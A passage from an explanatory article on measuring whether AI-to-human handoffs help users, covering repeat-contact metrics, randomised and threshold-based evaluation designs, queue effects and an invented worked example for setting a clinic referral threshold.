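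The chats that the AI finished alone are not a fair comparison for those handed to humans, because they were mostly the easier ones. About 73 percent concerned payments, compared with 41 percent of technical escalations. To measure the effect of a human takeover, an operator would have to randomise which chats are handed off.

The experiment answers the question many companies face of whether to replace a fully human service with an AI that workers supervise. With the supervised AI, Taobao customers who had standard problems in 2024 got faster chats but were less satisfied with them.

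### What customers notice at the transfer

A customer who has just failed to get help from a bot may not believe that a person has taken over. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied 138 agents at a company that delivers meals by subscription. Over a year, the company gave its agents access to an AI that suggested replies, with different agents starting on different dates. The data cover 256,934 chats, some of which began with a separate, fully automated bot.

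Agents with the AI replied 22 percent faster, and customers' messages were more positive by the end of the chat. But according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, customers who got a very quick reply after a bot had failed suspected they were still talking to a bot, and a longer pause improved their mood.

This is another reason to be careful with targets for the first reply. An agent who answers within three seconds will score well on a dashboard even as the customer asks again for a human. Slowing agents down seems a poor remedy, since it makes every customer wait longer and a bot can also pause. Zhang and Narayandas suggest instead telling the customer that a person is writing and that the AI only offers suggestions. The agent could also mention something specific from the conversation to help show that somebody has read it.

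The finding is weaker evidence about the effect of a pause than a trial that varied the pause itself would provide, because the company instead varied when agents got access to the AI. The study also measured the outcome by the tone of the customer's last message, but a customer can politely thank an agent for a refund that never arrives. If a customer left without replying, the last message was whatever they had written before, such as an unanswered question.

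Customers also notice whether they have to start again. Dada and colleagues distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one, from a cold transfer, in which the next agent gets no explanation. Customers in their survey said they preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait, though some might hang up if they actually had to wait. Transfers from chatbots are usually cold. At Taobao, the worker took over in the same chat, so customers did not have to join a new queue or find the right department.

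The consultancy Bain & Company thinks customers also ask for a person because they find a refusal from a bot less legitimate than the same refusal from a human, and want someone to argue with. The lower ratings at Taobao fit this explanation, since the AI and the workers followed the same procedures, but they fit others too. If Bain is right, some transfers will raise satisfaction without changing the answer. The operator should count these separately from transfers in which the person reverses a charge or finds a missing refund.

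### Customers who leave before anyone helps

In many live transfers the customer has to wait for a free agent, and some leave. The share who leave varies widely. In *Due Process on Hold* (2026), callers abandoned 54.5 percent of calls to the centres studied, which handle applications for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) reports a share below 3 percent at a large American call centre, but it covers only waits of less than 15 minutes, so it leaves out callers who waited longer and had a strong reason to hang up.

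People also differ in what they do after they leave. Erlang-A, a standard mathematical model of call centres, assumes that a caller who hangs up never calls back. SNAP applicants usually do, because they can't get benefits without an interview. Their repeat calls lengthen the queue, which makes more people hang up.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) includes a contact-centre model that allows for both. A caller who abandons the queue calls again with a certain probability, and otherwise the contact is lost. A caller who gets an answer may also have to call again. Let a be the share of callers who abandon, p the share of those who call again, and r the share of answered callers who call again. Then:

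share who call again = a · p + (1 − a) · r

share who abandon and never return = a · (1 − p)

Suppose a is 54.5 percent, as at the SNAP centres, and r is 20 percent. If 90 percent of those who hang up call again, repeat contact is 58 percent, and about 5 percent of all callers hang up and don't call again. If only 20 percent of those who hang up call again, repeat contact falls to 20 percent, but 44 percent of all callers hang up and don't call again. A manager who watched only repeat contact would think the second service was almost three times as good.

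The average time callers wait before hanging up can also mislead operators, by badly underestimating how long most customers will wait for a person. In a centre where 3 percent of callers hang up, the average covers only the least patient, because everyone else was answered before their patience ran out. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing* therefore uses a statistical method that counts a caller who was answered after two minutes as willing to wait at least that long.

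Chat makes abandonment harder to see, because a customer can walk away and leave the window open. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg (2023), in *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers*, explain that the service therefore can't be certain whether a customer has left or how long they were willing to wait. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines how to identify these customers and reduce the problems they cause for the service. As a first check, the operator can count the handed-off chats in which the customer writes nothing after the human agent's first message. Some of these customers will have solved the problem themselves, so the operator should contact a sample before counting all these chats as failures.

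Customers can also give up on the bot before any transfer, and the containment rate counts them as successes. According to Astvansh's *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (2025), companies don't know why customers use chat. Without knowing that, a company can't easily tell customers who gave up from those who got what they wanted.

### How to use repeat contact

Repeat contact is still one of the best inexpensive measures of resolution, because it covers customers who ignore surveys and measures behavior rather than stated opinions. An operator can make it more reliable by counting problems instead of chats. If every contact had a 43 percent chance of leading to another, as the average at Taobao suggests, a problem would take about 1.75 contacts (1 ÷ (1 − 0.43)). A rise of 6 percentage points would increase that to about 1.96. These figures are easier to interpret than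 a repeat rate because they show how many times a customer has to ask.

Besides using a window longer than the repair takes, the operator has to count repeat contacts through every channel. If a customer gives up on chat and phones the next day, the chat team's records may not show the repeat contact.

Why a customer returns also matters. At the meal-delivery company, some customers kept receiving the wrong meals because of a new fulfilment centre. Agents could explain the cause and offer a credit, which one customer said was "not a solution". Better handoffs would not have reduced those complaints while the deliveries were still wrong. But if a customer returns because the agent promised a refund and forgot to issue it, the handoff has failed.

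The operator then needs to find out whether the customers who don't return had their problems solved. For a refund or a locked account, it can check its own records to see whether the money went out or the customer logged in again. For other problems, it can contact a random sample of perhaps 200 of these customers a month and ask. Suppose that 1,000 customers reach a person, 300 return within the window, and 20 percent of the sampled non-returners still have the problem. Then about 140 of the 700 who didn't return still have an unsolved problem. If everyone who returned did so because the handoff hadn't solved their problem, the failure rate is about 44 percent, rather than 30.

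## Separate the effect of the handoff from the difficulty of the cases

A good deferral policy sends human agents the cases that the AI would most often get wrong, so customers who are handed off can have a higher failure rate even when the handoff helps them. For example, 44 percent of customers might still have their problem after a handoff, compared with 15 percent of those who stayed with the chatbot. If the chatbot would have failed 60 percent of the customers it handed off, the handoff prevented more than a quarter of those failures.

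Cases that are handed off can differ a great deal from those that aren't. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied software at Stanford Hospital that scores each patient's risk of suddenly getting worse. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician. Patients who reached that score had a median age of 79 and a median hospital stay of 9.2 days, compared with 66 years and 3.8 days for the other patients. Someone who compared the two groups without accounting for their difference in risk might conclude that alerts more than double the length of a hospital stay.

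The opposite mistake is to count only the users who reached a person. Suppose a chatbot hands off 200 users and would have solved the problem for 140 of them (70 percent) if it had carried on. Only 100 reach a person, who solves the problem for 90. Of the 100 who don't, 30 solve the problem themselves. The operator can report a 90 percent success rate among users who reached a person, but only 120 of the 200 (60 percent) had their problem solved, so the policy did harm. The intention-to-treat rule in medical trials guards against the same mistake. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* warns that analysing only the patients who complied, or grouping patients by the treatment they received, causes selection bias.

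An evaluator can adjust for recorded factors, such as age and type of complaint, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how frightened a user was. It is safer to arrange the handoffs so that similar users get different treatment.

### Randomise the handoff itself

The strongest design is to randomize handoffs in cases where nobody knows whether a person or the AI would do better. The software hands off each of these cases with a probability of one half. With enough users, the two groups will be alike in everything except the handoff, including things nobody recorded. The evaluator then compares everyone assigned to a handoff with everyone assigned to the AI, whether or not they reached a person. The second group provides the estimate of H(AI) used in the net-benefit formula.

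The trial must not randomly assign some users to stay with the AI, such as a man with crushing chest pain or a woman who says she is about to kill herself. The operator should also exclude users who ask for a person, cases that by law a person must handle, and cases in which the AI has already proved unreliable. Clinicians or experienced staff should write down these exclusions before the trial starts. Any user who becomes more unwell during the conversation should leave the AI's care at once, and an independent committee could stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse.

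The trial doesn't directly measure the effect of handoffs in the excluded cases, so an operator that finds no benefit from handing off mild back pain shouldn't stop handing off chest pain.

Palomba and colleagues call random deferral impractical or unethical, since real systems don't choose cases for a human at random. They are right when either the AI or the human is clearly the better choice. But when informed people disagree about which would do better, a fixed rule also gives some users the worse option, and without a trial the operator never finds out which users.

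When a person has to make every decision, the operator can't leave any cases to the AI, but it can still randomise whether the person sees the AI's proposal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money with the court as a condition of release. The judge received a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula in a random subset of hearings.

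The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of hearings when the judge was not given it and 25 percent when the judge was. The recommendations seem to have changed some decisions, but they did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy in predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new crime. This design measures whether the AI improves the person's decisions. To evaluate a sign-off, we need to know whether the person improves on the AI, which the trial can only partly measure.

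### Randomise the threshold or the encouragement

An operator that doesn't want to randomise individual handoffs can randomise the deferral threshold instead. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. For each new user, the software could instead pick 0.6 or 0.8 at random. Users who score below 0.6 stay with the AI either way, and users who score above 0.8 go to a person either way, so the choice affects only those who score in between.

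Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) describes it as a compromise between statistical and ethical aims, and mentions a university that used it to decide which new students to offer remedial English. In *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, Owen and Varian (2018) show that, in a simple model, the result becomes steadily more precise as the share of people in the randomised middle band grows. But with a wider band, more people miss a treatment their score suggests they need. An operator could start with a narrow band and widen it if nobody comes to harm.

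Researchers can also randomise a whole policy. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by an AI that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Since at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the threshold determined only whether a second would read it too.

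The trial's final outcome was well chosen. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that screening had missed and doctors then diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of the last one. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could be from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher than without it. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. This is good evidence that the whole policy is a reasonable replacement for double reading, but it can't show how much of the result came from the threshold, because the AI also helped the radiologists read the images.

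An operator that randomises a handoff rule should check that the rule changes which users reach a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised test of a new support assistant at Airbnb. Replies that the company classes as hard escalations fell from 5.60 to 3.08 percent, and soft escalations fell from 9.56 to 2.49 percent, but the number of actual handoffs stayed roughly the same. The share of users who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. Even a clear rise would be weak evidence about the value of handoffs, because their number hardly changed and the company had replaced much of the assistant's software at the same time.

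The operator may be unwilling to withhold referrals. It can then use a randomised encouragement design, in which everyone gets the referral and a random half also get extra encouragement to use the service, such as a reminder the next morning. Some people will ignore the encouragement and others will use the service without it. According to *Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning*, the design can still work as long as the encouraged group uses the service at a higher rate.

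*Instrumental variables for implementation science* describes a study of SNAP food benefits in North Carolina. Researchers could not ethically deny food aid to eligible older adults at random, but outreach to them was already randomized. The outreach raised enrolment from 0.7 to 5.3 percent, and the researchers used this difference to estimate that SNAP reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits.

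The estimate comes from one division:

effect on people who used the service because of the push = difference in outcomes / difference in reach rates

Suppose a reminder raises the reach rate from 20 to 30 percent and lowers the rate of harm from 5.0 to 4.8 percent. If the reminder worked only by getting people to the service, it reduced harm by 2 percentage points among those it persuaded (0.2 ÷ 0.10). That assumption can fail, because a kind message may comfort someone who never calls, and a nagging one may drive someone away from the chatbot. In both cases, the formula would wrongly attribute the change to the service. The result also covers only people whom a reminder can persuade, not those who would have called anyway or those who never would.

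An operator shouldn't estimate the benefit for users who reached a human by dividing the result of an ordinary handoff trial by the share of users who reached one. That calculation assumes the handoff had no effect on everyone else, but users who lost access to the chatbot and never reached a human may be worse off.

### Compare cases just above and just below the threshold

If the operator can't randomise anything, it can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 65 is probably much like one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the likely cause. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

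Gallo and colleagues used this method on the Stanford alerts. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold of 65. Among these patients, the median age was 78 above the threshold and 75 below it, a much smaller difference than in the hospital as a whole. The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. The alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points.

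The researchers checked the result in several ways. Patients' scores didn't bunch on one side of the threshold, as they might if staff had manipulated them, and age and other illnesses didn't change sharply there. Before the hospital switched on the alerts, there was no clear gap at 65 either.

Still, the evidence is not very strong. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it includes zero if the band is wider than 9 points on each side. Staff decide when to call the rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care, and they may have known about the alert, so fewer of these events may not mean that fewer patients got worse. The estimate for deaths was close to zero, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The result applies to patients with a score of about 65, not to those who score 90.

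Palomba and colleagues apply the same idea to deferral policies. The deferral score, k(x), replaces the hospital's risk score as the running variable, the number that ranks cases. The deferral threshold is the cutoff, the treatment is having a person decide, and the outcome is whether the final answer is correct. Each case has two possible outcomes, one if the AI answers and one if the person does, and the effect of deferring is the difference between them.

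What an evaluator can calculate depends on the data. In the first of two scenarios, the operator has stored the AI's answer for every case, including those that went to a person. No threshold comparison is necessary, because both answers exist for each deferred case:

effect on deferred cases = human accuracy on those cases − AI accuracy on the same cases

This differs from the usual measure, the rise in the accuracy of the whole human-AI team. Palomba and colleagues prove that the rise equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred. In one of their tests, on hate speech, sending a tenth of posts to a person raised the team's accuracy from 87.8 to 90.8 percent. That 3-point gain came entirely from the deferred posts, where the person was about 30 points more accurate than the AI.

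In the second scenario, the AI's answers to deferred cases are missing, perhaps because a company refuses to show them to an outside auditor. The evaluator then has only human answers above the threshold and only AI answers below it, and has to compare accuracy just above with accuracy just below. The difference is the effect of deferring a case at the threshold.

This works only if the accuracy of both the AI and the person would otherwise change smoothly around the threshold. That assumption would fail, for example, if experts tried harder because they knew the AI had handed off the case. Nobody can prove the assumption, but an evaluator can look for signs that it is false: scores that bunch at the threshold, a jump there in something the handoff can't have affected, such as the user's age, or a jump in accuracy at a fake threshold where the handoff decision doesn't change.

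Palomba and colleagues tested both scenarios on five datasets, using seven published methods for deciding what to defer. For each dataset, the table gives the result for the most accurate method when it deferred about a tenth of cases.

| Dataset | Task | Human accuracy minus AI accuracy on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Artificial data with a simulated expert | About 42 points |
| Photos | Sort images into ten categories | About 27 points |
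| Hate speech | Detect offensive or hateful posts | About 30 points |
| Chest X-rays | Detect a cloudy area in the lungs | About 18 points |
| Galaxies | Decide whether a galaxy looks smooth | About 10 points (could be due to chance) |

Choosing the right cases to hand off mattered a great deal. On the photos, the person was only about 2 points more accurate than the AI across the whole test set. On the galaxies, people did worse than the AI whenever the policy deferred more than about 30 percent of cases.

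On the X-rays, deferring clearly improved accuracy for male patients but not for female patients. The researchers conclude that deferral benefits only the men, which seems too strong because the test set had only about 880 images and a real benefit for women could easily have gone undetected. But any operator that stores the AI's answers can and should make the same check.

The threshold comparison was less informative. It worked as it should on the synthetic data. When the policy deferred 80 percent of cases, the person was about 36 points less accurate than the AI at the threshold, which suggested that the policy was deferring too much. The person was about 49 points more accurate when it deferred 40 percent, which suggested too little deferral. The team was most accurate at deferral rates between these two. On the four real datasets, most of the estimates could have been due to chance,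 partly because few cases fell near the threshold. The galaxy results also failed several of the checks because so many cases had nearly the same score that accuracy changed greatly with a tiny change in score.

Storing the AI's answers is therefore much better than relying on the threshold later. Storage costs almost nothing, and it lets evaluators measure the handoff's effect for every deferred case rather than a few borderline ones.

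### What stored answers leave out

Stored answers work well for X-rays because a cloudy area is either there or not, no matter who looks, but a user's outcome depends on what happens after the answer.

Suppose the chatbot would have told the man with chest pain to rest at home, and the doctor who saw him found a blocked artery. The stored answer was wrong, but nobody knows whether the man would have rested, or whether his wife would have driven him to hospital an hour later anyway. Or suppose the chatbot would have told him to go to hospital, just as the doctor did. The handoff may still have saved his life, because he might have ignored the chatbot but obeyed the doctor. Comparing the accuracy of the two answers would miss that effect.

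Researchers call one form of this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcome can be observed. In Dane County, if the judge required cash bail, nobody could observe what the arrested person would have done after release without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore could not calculate exactly how well the formula would have done alone, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. They could still conclude that the formula alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes. For other operators, the range may be too wide to support a conclusion.

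Their method also assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw it. A sign-off can meet this condition if the patient gets the same message either way, but a referral or live transfer can't, because the user knows the AI has passed them on, and that alone may change what they do.

Stored answers are still a good first test. If the AI is more accurate than people on the cases it defers, the handoff needs some other justification, such as a doctor's ability to examine or persuade. To measure that kind of benefit, the operator has to let the AI act in some of the uncertain cases and follow what happens to the users.

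### How many users a trial needs

Suppose 5 percent of users come to harm if the AI carries on, and the operator hopes that a handoff will reduce this to 4 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 percent significance level, the standard formula is:

users per group = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.04. The numerator is 7.85 · (0.0475 + 0.0384), or about 0.674, and the denominator is 0.0001, so the trial needs about 6,700 users in each group.

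Because the formula squares the difference, diluting the effect greatly increases the number of users needed. If only half of the handed-off users reach a person and the rest do as well as they would have with the AI, harm falls to 4.5 percent instead of 4, and each group needs about 28,400 users. An encouragement that raises the reach rate by 10 points would reduce harm by only 0.1 points, and each group would need about 740,000 users. Encouragement designs therefore suit common outcomes, such as whether the user still has the problem a week later, better than rare ones.

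These numbers are for a trial in which the operator learns every user's outcome. Suppose instead that a crisis referral trial has 1,000 users in each group, and 400 in each group answer the follow-up message, about the same rate as in the Koko trial. Of those who answer, 200 in the treatment group and 160 in the control group say they used a crisis service. The rates are 50 and 40 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points in favour of the treatment.

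But 600 people in each group did not answer. If none of the missing treatment users used a service and all of the missing control users did, the rates are 20 percent (200 of 1,000) and 76 percent (760 of 1,000), a difference of −56 points. If the reverse is true, the rates are 80 and 16 percent, a difference of +64 points. The true difference could lie anywhere between −56 and +64 points.

Neither extreme is likely, and an evaluator can narrow the range by making assumptions about the missing users, but can't use the data to check whether those assumptions are right. A larger trial with the same response rate would have the same range. If the rates among those who answered stayed at 50 and 40 percent, about 91 percent of users would have to answer for the whole range to be above zero.

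Outcomes should therefore come from records where possible, such as hospital admissions, bank refunds, or prescriptions collected from a pharmacy. Where no records exist, the operator can randomly pick 100 of the 600 missing users in each group and spend its follow-up budget on them, phoning several times if they have agreed to be called. Hearing from 90 of those 100 would tell the operator far more than hearing from another 90 volunteers, because the 100 represent everyone who is missing.

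### When users share a queue

Randomising users one at a time can also overstate the benefit of a wider rollout if they all wait for the same staff. Suppose a clinic hands off a random half of its borderline cases, and staff answer within 2 minutes. When the clinic later hands off all of them, the wait grows to 20 minutes and much of the benefit disappears.

The shared queue can also distort the trial. Some users in the AI group will ask for a person on their own and have to wait behind the users whom the trial handed off. This wait makes their outcomes worse, so the handoff group looks better by comparison. The harm that the net-benefit formula counts in W would then appear in the trial as a benefit of handoffs.

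*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models trials in which participants share a limited number of staff. If no staff are added, recruiting more participants makes a trial more likely to detect an effect only up to a point, after which longer waits shrink the effect and make it harder to detect. An operator that recruits 6,700 users per group without hiring anyone could therefore conclude that handoffs don't work when the problem is too few staff.

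Their remedy is to plan staffing and sample size together. The service needs enough staff for the average workload plus a reserve for busy moments, and the reserve only needs to grow with the square root of the number of users. If 400 users keep 20 staff busy on average and need a reserve of 10, then 1,600 users keep 80 busy and need a reserve of 20. The total is then 100 staff, compared with 120 if the reserve grew in proportion to the number of users.

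To measure the effect on the queue, the operator has to randomise whole queues instead of users. It can do this by site if each clinic has its own staff. Randomising clinics that all transfer calls to one national centre would not help, because their patients would still wait in the same queue. The operator can also randomise by worker, as Alibaba did, which let Wang and colleagues measure the effect on workers' other chats.

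Services can't always keep users in the group they were randomly assigned to. *Integrating social services with disease investigation*, a trial of COVID-19 contact tracing, randomly assigned ZIP codes to a specialist team or the ordinary service, but case numbers and staffing varied so much that some cases had to go to the other team. An operator should expect this on its busiest days, record every such case, and analyse users by the group they were originally assigned to. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the days when the queue mattered most.

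A service with only one queue can randomise periods, an approach called a switchback. For example, the software can pick the high or the low deferral threshold at random each day and apply it to everyone. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which discusses the method for internet traffic, points out two drawbacks. Analysts usually treat each period as a single data point, so a two-month trial with daily periods has about 60 data points, however many people use the service. One period can also affect the next. A backlog from a day with many handoffs may last into the following morning, and customers with unsolved problems may call back later in the week, when the other threshold is in use. The operator can leave the first hours of each day out of the comparison and attribute a repeat call to the day of the first call.

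Randomising sites or workers also requires more users, because people at the same site tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where m is the number of users per site and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a site. With 100 users per site and a ρ of only 0.01, the required sample rises from 6,700 users per group to about 13,400.

An evaluator may be able to avoid some of this problem by using a mathematical model of the queue. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can make the results of a switchback more precise. The paper's model has one server and customers who decide whether to join the queue after seeing its length and a price. With this model, an evaluator can also randomise the price for individual customers and estimate how a small price change for everyone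 would alter the average rate at which the service handles customers. A crisis line with forty counsellors and callers who can't see the queue would need a different model, and an evaluator would have to check that model's predictions against real waiting times before trusting its estimates.

Whichever design an operator uses, Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting the level of service during the trial alongside the results. A handoff that helped when people waited 2 minutes may not help at a clinic where they wait 20.

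## Set the deferral threshold: a worked example

An operator can set its deferral threshold using estimates of how much harm users suffer with and without a handoff. In this invented example, a health assistant refers 10,000 users a month to a clinic and then stops advising them about the problem. A user counts as harmed if they still have a serious untreated problem 14 days later. The example excludes obvious emergencies, which the assistant sends to an ambulance regardless of the threshold.

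Of the 10,000 users, 6,000 reach a clinician, and 3 percent of those (180) come to harm. The other 4,000 do not, and 9 percent of them (360) come to harm, for a total of 540. The operator estimates, from a trial that randomised handoffs, that 500 users (5 percent) would have come to harm if the AI had continued with all 10,000. The handoff therefore adds 40 cases of harm a month.

Harm rose by 8 percent among everyone handed off, but a dashboard would probably show a success. The clinic has records only of the patients it saw, so the easiest comparison is between their 3 percent harm rate after a handoff and the 5 percent rate with the AI, an apparent fall of 40 percent.

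### The break-even reach rate

Users who reach a clinician do well, so the operator may want to get more of them there. The net-benefit formula gives the reach rate it needs. If nobody else has to wait longer, the handoff breaks even when:

3r + 9(1 − r) = 5

The answer is r = 2/3. The operator has to get about 667 more users to a clinician each month, and there are 6 fewer cases of harm for every 100 of these users.

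This assumes that the two harm rates stay at 3 and 9 percent as the reach rate changes, but they may change too. Suppose a reminder mostly brings in people with milder problems, 5 percent of whom would have come to harm without a clinician. Getting 667 of them to the clinic prevents about 13 cases of harm instead of 40. The reach rate is then two-thirds, but total harm is 527 cases, still more than with the AI alone. If the reminder brought in the sickest users, the handoff would break even at a lower reach rate.

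*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar minimum, the lowest success rate human reviewers can have while they and the AI together still meet a reliability target. The clinic needs such a figure too. With a reach rate of 60 percent, the handoff breaks even only if harm among the patients clinicians see falls from 3 percent to about 2.3 percent.

### Keep helping users who don't arrive

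The operator could also let the assistant keep advising users until they see a clinician. If harm among the 4,000 who never arrive then falls to 5 percent, 200 of them come to harm instead of 360. That brings the total to 380 without the clinic hiring anyone.

The 5 percent is an average for the whole group, and people who don't arrive may be sicker or have more trouble following advice. If 7 percent of them came to harm even with the AI's help, the total would be 460, still below 500. Continued help might also lead some users to put off the clinic. If 1,000 fewer people went, the total would be 400 at the original rates. Stopping the AI's help would be the better policy only if the operator's errors were larger than these, or if the AI's advice were itself the danger.

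### Split the users by risk

So far the example has treated all 10,000 users alike. The next table separates the 2,000 with the highest risk scores from the rest, again assuming that the AI stops helping after the handoff.

| | 2,000 highest-risk users | Other 8,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the AI carries on | 300 (15%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| Harm among those who reach a clinician | 72 of 1,200 (6%) | 108 of 4,800 (2.25%) |
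| Harm among those who don't | 128 of 800 (16%) | 232 of 3,200 (7.25%) |
| Total harm with the handoff | 200 | 340 |
| Break-even reach rate | 10% | 95% |

The handoff prevents 100 cases of harm in the first group and causes 140 in the second. In the first group, many people need an examination or a treatment that the AI can't provide, so they lose little when it stops helping. In the second, the AI could have solved many users' problems, for example by explaining which medicine to ask a pharmacist for. Those users lose a lot if they never reach the clinic and gain only a little if they do.

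No realistic reminder will raise the second group's reach rate to 95 percent, so the operator should stop handing these users off, or at least keep the AI's help available to them after a handoff.

| Policy | Harm per month | Patients clinicians see |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps everyone | 500 | 0 |
| Hand off everyone, and the AI stops | 540 | 6,000 |
| Hand off the 2,000 highest-risk users, and the AI stops | 400 | 1,200 |
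| Hand off the 2,000 highest-risk users, and the AI keeps helping those who don't arrive | 392 | 1,200 |
| Hand off everyone, and the AI keeps helping those who don't arrive | 380 | 6,000 |

The last policy has the lowest total, but it needs 4,800 more appointments than the one above it to prevent 12 cases of harm. If those appointments delay other patients enough to cause more than 12 cases among them, the last policy is worse. A clinic with idle staff might still choose it. For most clinics, the better choice is probably to hand off the 2,000 and let the AI keep helping.

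### Judge a threshold by the cases nearest to it

The boundary at 2,000 users was arbitrary. To find a better one, the operator can rank users by risk and compare harm in bands of 500, again with the AI stopping after the handoff.

| Users, from highest risk | Harm with the AI | Harm with the handoff | Effect of the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 110 | 60 | 50 fewer |
| 501 to 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 30 fewer |
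| 1,001 to 1,500 | 60 | 45 | 15 fewer |
| 1,501 to 2,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 fewer |
| 2,001 to 2,500 | 30 | 33 | 3 more |

Across the first 2,000 users, the handoff prevents an average of 25 cases per band. An operator that expected the same from the next band of 500 would lower the threshold and cause 3 more cases. The average includes the sickest users, whom the clinic would see under either threshold, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on the users whom a change would affect.

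The operator should therefore judge a threshold by the cases nearest to it. It should lower the threshold only if the users just below it would do better with a handoff, after counting any harm to others who wait longer. It should raise the threshold if the users just above it gain too little. Handing off the fourth band takes up about 300 appointments and prevents 5 cases. If using those appointments causes more than 5 cases of harm among other patients, the clinic should hand off only the first 1,500 users.

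Newborn care provides a real example. Doctors class babies under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and these babies tend to get more care. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* used US birth records from 1983 to 2002 to compare babies just above and just below that weight. Heavier babies usually survive more often, but one-year mortality was about one percentage point lower just below 1,500 grams than just above it. The extra care seems to have been saving lives at the threshold, which is a reason to consider extending it to slightly heavier babies, though the comparison gives little evidence about whether it would help babies of 3,000 grams.

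Doctors also set thresholds by weighing missed illnesses against unnecessary treatment. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines a treatment threshold as the risk at which a decision-maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. A threshold of 5 percent implies that missing one illness is as bad as treating 19 people unnecessarily (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The usual calculation counts the full benefit of treatment for every sick patient above the threshold. For a referral, this overstates the benefit, because some of those patients never arrive.

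Ranking users by risk also assumes that those at highest risk gain most from a handoff. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, checked this assumption with data from five randomised trials of interventions ranging from job training to acupuncture for headaches. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

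*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treating people whom a model expected to benefit reduced cardiovascular risk by an estimated 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 points for treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130. Inoue helped develop this approach, and predictions of who will benefit are often less accurate in a new group of patients.

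Most operators will not have the data to rank users by benefit. Sharma and Wilder found that ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk when the benefit estimates were accurate, but most of their trials had too little information to produce accurate estimates. There can also be moral reasons to put the people in most danger first, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. A reasonable compromise is to rank by risk and then measure the effect separately for each common type of problem. If high-risk users with one type of problem gain nothing from the clinic, the operator should look for a service that would help them, because they would still be in danger if left with the AI.

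### Which uncertainties could reverse the choice

In practice, every figure in the example would be an estimate. The next table changes one input at a time and shows the value at which each handoff policy would do just as well as the AI alone. Under both policies, the AI stops helping after the handoff.

| Input | Hand off everyone | Hand off the 2,000 highest-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Reach rate | 60% would have to be 67% | 60% would have to be 10% |
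| Harm among users who reach a clinician | 3% would have to be 2.3% | 6% would have to be 14.3% |
| Harm among users who don't | 9% would have to be 8% | 16% would have to be 28.5% |
| Harm if the AI carries on | 5% would have to be 5.4% | 15% would have to be 10% |
| Extra harm to others who wait | Already worse with none | 100 cases a month |

A small error in any of the first four inputs could reverse the conclusion about handing off everyone. The harm rate among users who never arrive is probably the least reliable input, because those users are the hardest to trace. Suppose the operator traced half of them and found a harm rate of 9 percent, but the rate in the other half was 7 percent. The overall rate would be 8 percent, and handing off everyone would do no net harm.

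Handing off the highest-risk users could still be the right choice even if the inputs were off by much more. A change in the rate of harm with the AI is most likely to reverse that conclusion, since a new model might well cut the rate from 15 to 10 percent.

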